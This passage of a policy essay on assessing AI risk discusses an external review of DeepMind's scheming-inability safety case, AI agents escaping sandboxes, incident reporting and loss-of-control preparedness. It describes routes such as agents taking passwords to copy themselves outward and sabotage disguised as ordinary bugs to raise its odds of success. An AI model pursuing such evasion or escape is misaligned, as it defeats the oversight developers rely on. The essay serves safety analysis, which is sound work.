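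An AI developer could similarly promise that the chance of its models causing more than 100 deaths in a single incident will stay below 1 in 10,000 a year. Because that promise doesn't specify a route to harm, it would cover the hospital dosing error, which SB 53's definition leaves out. Developers instead mostly set capability thresholds, which Ziosi and colleagues describe as a proxy for risk.

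The obstacle is showing that a model meets the limit. Suppose that a developer runs a model many times and sees no failure. To be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below $p$ per run, it needs $n$ runs such that

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05, \quad \text{or roughly} \quad n \ge \frac{3}{p}.$$

Showing that a system meets a limit of 1 in 10,000 per run therefore takes about 30,000 clean runs, which is feasible. Showing the same for the aviation limit would take three billion flight-hours, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flying. Aircraft makers have to rely on other evidence, including their knowledge of how the parts work, and AI developers know much less about how their systems work. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model doesn't behave better when it recognises a test.

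The harm can be as difficult to specify as the probability. Deaths are easy to define, but a unit of damage to people's rights is harder to define. Developers also disagree about which baseline to use. Many estimate *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds to a baseline such as a competitor's latest model. Ziosi and colleagues warn of a "boiling frog" effect, in which each model adds only a little risk to the one before and the total keeps rising unnoticed. Meta's revised framework avoids part of this problem. It includes an outcome only if people could not bring it about without general-purpose AI, so a new model from another company doesn't change the baseline.

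### Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The following year, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, tested it by searching for routes to harm that it had overlooked. (Steve Barrett also led the STPA study.) The argument ran as follows:

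1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both *stealth* as good as that of the most skilled humans and at least basic *situational awareness*. Stealth here is the ability to get round oversight unnoticed, and situational awareness is knowledge of what the model is and where it is running, along with the ability to use that knowledge.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of the two.
3. So it could not cause severe harm.

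Google DeepMind cited published research for situational awareness and relied on a comparison with employees for stealth. It argued that ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company, so an AI system under similar oversight would need to be equally skilled at evading it. Its evidence for the second premise was the model's poor performance on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

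#### What the case was meant to cover

According to the reviewers, the paper's text repeatedly limits the argument to severe harm through scheming by a model used inside the company. The headline claim in its diagram, that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", has no such limit. The reviewers understood that the broad wording was intentional, because Google DeepMind assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming.

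Other limits were vague. Google DeepMind didn't define severe harm or make clear whether "internal deployment" meant its own offices or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. It expected the case to hold for immediate successors within four months. In other work it treats mistakes as a separate category of risk, but the reviewers couldn't tell whether this case was meant to cover them. They also couldn't tell whether the company had used the case to decide on a release or regarded it as research.

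#### The search for other routes

Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the work for three months. They had little contact with Google DeepMind, which clarified the main claim beforehand and could comment on a draft. They defined severe harm as losses of more than $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They then drew a model of the whole system with eleven components, including the agent's memory, its tools, the monitors and the staff who approve its work. Google DeepMind's tests had mainly examined one of the eleven, the language model itself.

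The reviewers brainstormed ways this system could cause severe harm. The most useful group of scenarios begins with an employee making an ordinary mistake.

| Scenario | What goes wrong | Abilities the model needs |
|---|---|---|
| Badly isolated test | A researcher gives an agent a privileged account and open internet access. It takes passwords and sets itself up on an outside system | Hacking and long-range planning |
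| Coding assistant | An agent changes server settings, and a colleague approves the change. Under normal load, the new settings cause a widespread cloud outage | Writing and changing code |
| Security tool | An agent's hurried repair passes its tests but contains a new weakness, which attackers find | Hacking and coding |

In all three, stealth and situational awareness would help the model but aren't necessary. Someone may have put the network plans in its instructions, so it wouldn't have to work out where it is, and a tired reviewer may approve a change that the model hasn't hidden.

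The paper is dated 27 April 2026, about a month before OpenAI's agents first reached the internet without permission. The first scenario closely resembles Anthropic's test incidents, one of which had already happened in January without anyone noticing. The reviewers also warned that copies of a model might coordinate through shared resources to do what none could do alone, which is close to what happened at OpenAI. This is good evidence that searching backwards from harm can find real routes in advance, but weaker evidence that a developer would have acted on them. The reviewers rated all three scenarios moderately plausible and also listed misconfigured robots, financial crashes and mass surveillance, so the list did not single out the test environment as the place to look first.

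#### How far accidents refute the claim

The reviewers also looked for historical counterexamples to the first premise and considered two accidents especially clear. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in Britain alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. Nobody had hidden anything in either case. Knight Capital is the weaker example because its loss was less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion minimum.

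The CrowdStrike update alone refutes the broad claim that ordinary oversight can be trusted to prevent severe harm from any cause, because ordinary oversight failed to stop it. A model that cannot scheme could still make the same sort of mistake.

The narrower claim about scheming is harder to refute with an accident. The accident shows that a harmful change can pass review when nobody disguises it, and a scheming model could submit the same change, but it doesn't show how often this would work. Software companies approve enormous numbers of changes, and we remember the rare one that crashed millions of computers, so a saboteur couldn't count on the same result.

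A model's chance of success depends heavily on what happens when an attempt fails. Suppose each harmful change has a 1% chance of getting through. If the developer shuts the model down the first time it catches one, the model's overall chance of success is about 1%. If reviewers take each one for an ordinary bug, correct it and let the model carry on, the chance that at least one gets through in 100 attempts is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. Passing off sabotage as a bug is itself a form of stealth, as Google DeepMind could reply, but it hardly requires the skill of the best human deceivers, because most bugs look innocent anyway. So the accidents leave some role for stealth but cast serious doubt on the level that the safety case required.

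The reviewers mention a more relevant case only in passing. In 2008 the French bank Société Générale lost about €4.9 billion after a trader concealed unauthorised bets. His deception supports the idea that stealth matters, but it worked for long enough under ordinary oversight to do severe damage.

The evidence on situational awareness had a similar gap. Google DeepMind cited papers to show that severe harm requires situational awareness, but one of them also discusses failures that don't require it, such as *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits flaws in the way its work is scored.

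#### One missing ability or two

Because the first premise was that both abilities are necessary, Google DeepMind had to show only that the model lacked one. This is risky if either turns out to be unnecessary. A model that lacks stealth but has situational awareness would pass, even though the reviewers think it might persuade staff to relax their oversight. The reviewers recommended that the company show that the model lacks both.

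The reviewers also found the tests narrower than their number suggested. In nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness, the model had to notice that it couldn't finish a task without editing a configuration file. They considered the results moderate evidence that the model couldn't do the test tasks, but weak evidence about what it could do in real use.

The case was also bound to become outdated, since developers want their models to understand their surroundings. Meta now uses some of the same tests, and in its July 2026 results, Gemini 3.1 Pro, a later Google model, passed three of four stealth tests from Google DeepMind.

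The reviewers held the case to the standard for a deployment decision, which may be too strict for a research paper. They also praised it for being unusually clear about its structure and weaknesses. That clarity made the review possible, because Google DeepMind had written down the premise that failed. Reviewers have much less to check when a developer reports only test scores.

### What the searchers still have to think of

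All these methods widen the search beyond the model's abilities to employees, permissions, timing and the rest of the system. But Meta's workshops, the boxes in an STPA diagram and the reviewers' brainstorming all depend on what the people involved know. Published lists of AI risks can help, though Ziosi and colleagues relay a warning that such lists may seem more complete than they are.

The reviewers of the Gemini case suggest that outsiders write their own list of routes before they read the developer's, then compare the two. This would be inexpensive, and it is sensible given the experiments with fault trees, in which people who saw a shortened list hardly noticed what was missing.

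Two independent lists also give a rough idea of how many routes both have missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. If the developer finds $a$ routes, the reviewers find $b$, and $m$ are on both lists, the estimated total is

$$N \approx \frac{a \times b}{m}.$$

Suppose the developer lists 20 routes and the reviewers list 15, with 10 in common. The estimated total is 30. Together they have found 25, so about five are still missing. If only three were in common, the estimate would be 100, and both sides would have reason to distrust their lists.

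The estimate is usually too low, because both teams tend to find the obvious routes and miss the obscure ones. It also covers only the number of routes, and one missing route could carry more risk than all the others together. The estimate is most useful when the two teams have different knowledge. The reviewers of the Gemini case were specialists in safety engineering, AI governance and machine learning, much like a developer's own safety staff. For the insurer, a second team that included a claims clerk would probably find more than another team of security engineers.

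## Protection that does not depend on the route

Even two teams with very different knowledge can miss the same route. Some safeguards still work when that happens, because they act on the harm itself or on a step that many routes share. For example, encrypting the insurer's backups protects a copy whether it is stolen or misplaced.

### Prevention, response and resilience

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, sort protection into three layers. *Prevention* stops a catastrophe from starting, *response* stops it from growing into a global one, and *resilience* keeps enough people alive to recover. A danger has to get past all three, so its probability of causing extinction is

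$$p = c \times g \times e,$$

where $c$ is the chance that it causes a catastrophe, $g$ the chance that the catastrophe then becomes global, and $e$ the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction. If these are 10%, 20% and 5%, for example, $p$ is 0.1%. Halving any of the three halves $p$, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise working on whichever is easiest to halve.

The same reasoning applies to smaller disasters. With several routes, the total risk is roughly the sum of these products, one for each route. Better locks on a laboratory lower $c$ for one route, the accidental escape of a virus. But hospitals and health officials who can halve $g$ for every epidemic also halve the terms for epidemics that start by routes nobody anticipated, because they have to cope with an outbreak whoever or whatever started it.

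Later layers of protection aren't always more general. Some preventive measures, such as restricting access to dangerous information, cover many routes, and some responses, such as an antidote to a particular poison, cover only one.

### All-hazards planning and Hurricane Katrina

Emergency managers call their version of this idea the *all-hazards approach*. They prepare the same people, equipment and procedures for any large emergency, including attacks, accidents and natural disasters. In *Homeland Security* (2005), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 36 abilities that the Department of Homeland Security wanted police, fire and medical services to have.

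| Stage | Abilities on the list | Useful for all hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | 5 | 0 |
| Protection | 5 | 4 |
| Response | 21 | 21 |
| Recovery | 3 | 3 |
| Common to every stage | 2 | 2 |

This is the pattern we would expect from the three layers, though the zero for prevention is partly due to the department defining prevention as stopping terrorists. Its officials also estimated that about 80% of the necessary tasks were the same in every scenario they had planned for. One expert told GAO that the response to the 2001 attack on the Pentagon had combined the ordinary routines for a plane crash, a building fire, a collapsed structure, a crime scene and crowd control.

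The department's planning and spending were less general. Twelve of its 15 scenarios were terrorist attacks, and nearly three-quarters of its 2005 grants for emergency services went to programmes focused on terrorism. Seven weeks after GAO published these figures, Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans and killed more than 1,500 people along the Gulf Coast.

Before Hurricane Katrina, New Orleans' head of homeland security, Terry Ebbert, asked to spend grant money on cheap aluminium boats for flood rescues. According to *A Failure of Initiative*, a House of Representatives inquiry report, officials refused because the grants were for preparing for terrorism. *Hurricane Katrina* (2006), by the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, reports that when the city flooded, its fire department had no boats and its police had five. Yet GAO had listed sabotage of a dam or dike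 as the terrorist equivalent of a flood. The boats would have been useful whether a storm or terrorists had breached the levees.

The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general concluded that a focus on terrorism had left the department unable to deal with the aftermath of Hurricane Katrina, according to WUNC's *Report Slams Homeland Response to Katrina* (2006). The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says to Scrap FEMA* reported that the Senate inquiry made a similar accusation against the Bush administration.

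However, there is good evidence against this as the main explanation. A former official told the House inquiry that cities could buy equipment for natural disasters if it would also help in an attack, and the 2004 grants paid for $925 million of communications equipment with both uses. The Senate committee found that FEMA, the federal emergency agency, had never built the capacity to handle a catastrophe, even before it joined the department. According to CBS News, the House report's overall verdict was that "passivity did the most damage".

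A storm like Katrina was also on the list. In 2004 officials rehearsed for an imaginary "Hurricane Pam", which they thought could threaten 60,000 lives in New Orleans, but their plans were still incomplete when Katrina came, so naming the scenario didn't protect the city either. The focus on terrorism probably made a poor response worse by diverting money and training from what floods require. The Coast Guard's success is better evidence for general readiness. It had trained extensively for disasters, moved its people and equipment out of the storm's path but kept them close, and let leaders on the spot make decisions.

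### Finding a disease nobody was looking for

A small biological attack with a common organism would look much like a natural outbreak, so one system can watch for both. The usual laboratory test for a virus detects a stretch of genetic code that the test's designers chose in advance. *Metagenomic sequencing* instead reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample and compares them with databases of known organisms. Chinese scientists used it to identify the virus that causes COVID-19 in fluid from patients' lungs.

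Patient samples contain a lot of the virus, but someone has to fall ill and see a doctor who orders the test. A sewage sample covers thousands of people, including those without symptoms, but the virus is a minute part of what it contains. Suppose that when 1% of a city catches a new virus in a week, one in every ten million fragments comes from that virus, and that analysts need 100 such fragments to be confident. They then have to read a billion fragments. At $2,000 per billion, a daily sample costs $730,000 a year. To detect the virus when only 0.1% of people are catching it, they need ten times as many fragments, which raises the cost to $7.3 million. If infections double every four days, the extra money buys about 13 days. (These figures are invented, and real ones vary widely between viruses and laboratories.)

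Whether 13 days are worth $6.6 million a year depends on what health officials would do with them. The analysts also have to recognise the danger, since sewage is full of unfamiliar but harmless bacteria. One sign is a genetic sequence that keeps doubling week after week, which a dangerous epidemic should produce whether it came from an animal, a laboratory accident or a weapon made with an AI model's help. Sewage sampling works whichever company's model the weapon-maker used, but it misses some threats, including chemical weapons, toxins and viruses that hardly reach the sewers.

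### Reporting AI incidents

The nearest equivalent for AI is to notice and report incidents without first having a theory of how they arise. Victims can do part of this, as Hugging Face did in July 2026, but the victims that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing. A developer therefore can't rely on outsiders to find what its own monitoring misses.

Laws that require reports could bring scattered signs together, but Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 mostly require a report only after harm has occurred. Under SB 53, for example, the theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls. A rule that applies only after harm would not have covered the early warnings at OpenAI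 in May 2026.

The World Health Organization's rules are a better model. They require governments to report even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues propose the same rule for three AI events: help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the theft of model weights, and a developer's loss of control over a model. For other incidents they ask eight questions in sequence, covering severity, spread across borders, near misses and whether several small incidents share a cause.

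They tried this scheme on ten incidents. Five warranted international coordination, two an alert and three no international response. Sexual deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok, which peaked at about 6,700 an hour, qualified for an international response only when grouped, because each image did limited harm but together they did a great deal. Even then, the result depended partly on judgement, because the deepfakes didn't reach the required severity in any single category of the scheme's numerical scale.

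For ongoing harms, such as a chatbot's effects on vulnerable users, Gomez and colleagues suggest copying banks, which expect some fraud and raise the alarm when losses exceed a set tolerance. OpenAI has estimated that around 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. An alarm for each of them would sound constantly, but a sudden rise in their number would be informative. A set tolerance would also cover deaths that happen one at a time and so fall outside a rule about single incidents.

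The scheme still depends on the route in one respect, because its first question is whether AI was a cause. In the hospital dosing accident described earlier, doctors would see overdoses long before anyone suspected the software. They would need somewhere to report the overdoses before anyone knew whether AI was a cause.

### Responding to a loss of control

Someone also has to act on the reports. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) proposed that the American government learn from counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning, where experts prepare without knowing a threat's exact nature or timing. A RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. It recommended a shared definition, regular drills, whistleblower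 protection and containment measures that are quick to put into effect. It also warned that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the danger.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, distinguish three degrees of loss of control. A *deviation* causes little harm and is fairly easy to contain. *Bounded* loss of control does great damage, but people can still stop it, perhaps at great cost. *Strict* loss of control is permanent, as in human extinction. An emergency plan is useful for the first two, but only measures taken beforehand can help with the third.

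Their main proposal is therefore a form of general prevention. Researchers disagree about which abilities would let an AI system escape control, so Stix and colleagues would limit three things outside the model:

- *Deployment context*: where people use the system and for what. Scanning a military archive is less dangerous than choosing military targets.
- *Affordances*: the resources through which it can affect the world, such as an internet connection.
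- *Permissions*: what it may do with those resources.

Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented its own test incidents, but OpenAI's agents escaped from a sandbox meant to isolate them. Isolating a model doesn't require guessing its aim, but someone has to find weaknesses in the isolation before the model does.

Stix and colleagues also rely on a necessary condition. They argue that loss of control is implausible without a malfunction, by which they mean either misaligned goals or an ordinary fault. This argument is safer than most of its kind because the category of malfunction is so broad. But someone could deliberately build an AI system to resist all control, including its builder's, and that system would be working as intended.

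### Ngo's "misaligned coalitions"

In his talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models* (2024), Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, suggested dropping the usual division between misuse, in which people use AI to do harm, and misalignment, in which an AI system does harm on its own initiative. He proposed planning instead against *misaligned coalitions*, groups of people and AI systems that try to seize power illegitimately. Such a coalition could be a terrorist group or a corporation that breaks the law. Ngo thinks defenders usually don't need to know whether the people or the AI systems are in charge.

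Ngo argues that the same technical work serves both cases. A developer needs many of the same tools to monitor its models as it does to monitor users for criminal requests. A model with a saboteur's hidden instruction and one that is secretly waiting to pursue its own goals both change their behaviour suddenly in response to some input, so the methods for finding them are similar. Ngo considers the size of the coalition more important than its leadership. For example, making models freely available might help terrorists build biological weapons, but it might also help everyone else defend against a government that would have such models anyway.

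*AI-enabled coups*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds that the ways a small group could use AI to seize power are mostly also available to an AI system seizing power itself. Audits, monitoring and protection against insiders would help with both. CNAS (2026), an American security policy think tank, agrees that many tools work against both tampering and misalignment, but notes that misalignment can arise in training without any adversary and may get worse as systems become more capable. Catching every saboteur would therefore not prevent all misalignment.

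Ngo's proposal makes the actor matter less but still assumes a particular aim. The agents that attacked Hugging Face might look like one of his coalitions, but they had no apparent interest in power. The programmers in the dosing accident wanted nothing illegitimate. In her talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, the AI researcher Anca Dragan treats accidents as a separate category and calls it imperative to be clear about the technical paths that lead to harm. The two positions are compatible if they apply to different jobs. An engineer has to know why a model misbehaved to correct its training, but not to disconnect it.

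### Harm that cannot be undone

Response helps only if there is something left to save. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call a risk "large" if its effects are already global when people first get a chance to react, as with a big asteroid. Spending on response is then futile, except for measures prepared in advance, such as food stores. The insurer faces the same problem if a thief publishes every file at once, because nobody can make the medical histories private again.

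Many harms are irreversible for each victim but reach more victims over time. A hospital that notices a pattern after ten deaths from the dosing error could still save thousands of people elsewhere. The clerk's script copies the insurer's files a few hundred at a time, so an alarm on the first night would protect most customers.

### When to pay for a named route

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues explain how to divide money between layers but not between different risks. The unlisted share of the risk can help with that decision. Suppose a developer believes that one route accounts for half of its listed risk, and that it could pay for a safeguard that removes 80% of the risk from that route. For the same price, it could buy a general safeguard that removes 20% of the risk from every route, listed or not. (These figures are invented.)

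| Share of true risk on the list | Cut from the named safeguard | The same, if half the removed risk moves | Cut from the general safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 36% | 18% | 20% |
| 70% | 28% | 14% | 20% |
| 50% | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| 30% | 12% | 6% | 20% |

If no harm moves to other routes, the named safeguard is better as long as the list covers more than half of the true risk. Against an attacker who adapts, the general safeguard is better in every row. But it removes 20% of the risk only if people have time to respond. If it stops half of the harms that develop slowly, and those make up only 10% of the risk, it removes 5%, and the named safeguard is better in every row. General defences can do very little against a fast and likely danger, so a developer whose tests show that its model helps novices make a weapon should block that help first.

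A government can pay for sewage sampling, but usually only the developer can retrain a private company's model. The developer has little reason to pay for the sampling. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that society underinvests in response because everyone shares the benefits while a few bear the costs. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud companies and governments would file plans stating what they would do in a given emergency and what resources they would use. Companies might lose a deposit if they failed to act. The registry would still rely on a list of scenarios, written by an independent panel, but a plan for cutting off a rogue agent's computing power could be useful in several emergencies that the panel hadn't described.

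General defences also lose funding because their benefit is hard to show. Police can point to a foiled plot, but a rescue boat that sits unused for ten years looks like waste. GAO couldn't easily tell what billions of dollars in grants had achieved, because emergency services had no comparable performance standards. After Katrina, GAO called for realistic tests of the abilities needed in a catastrophe. An AI developer could run a similar test by having outsiders choose an emergency its staff haven't seen, then timing how long the staff take to stop every running agent, cancel its passwords and reach the companies it has contacted. When setting its budget, the developer could then consider that time alongside the test scores of safeguards against specific threats.
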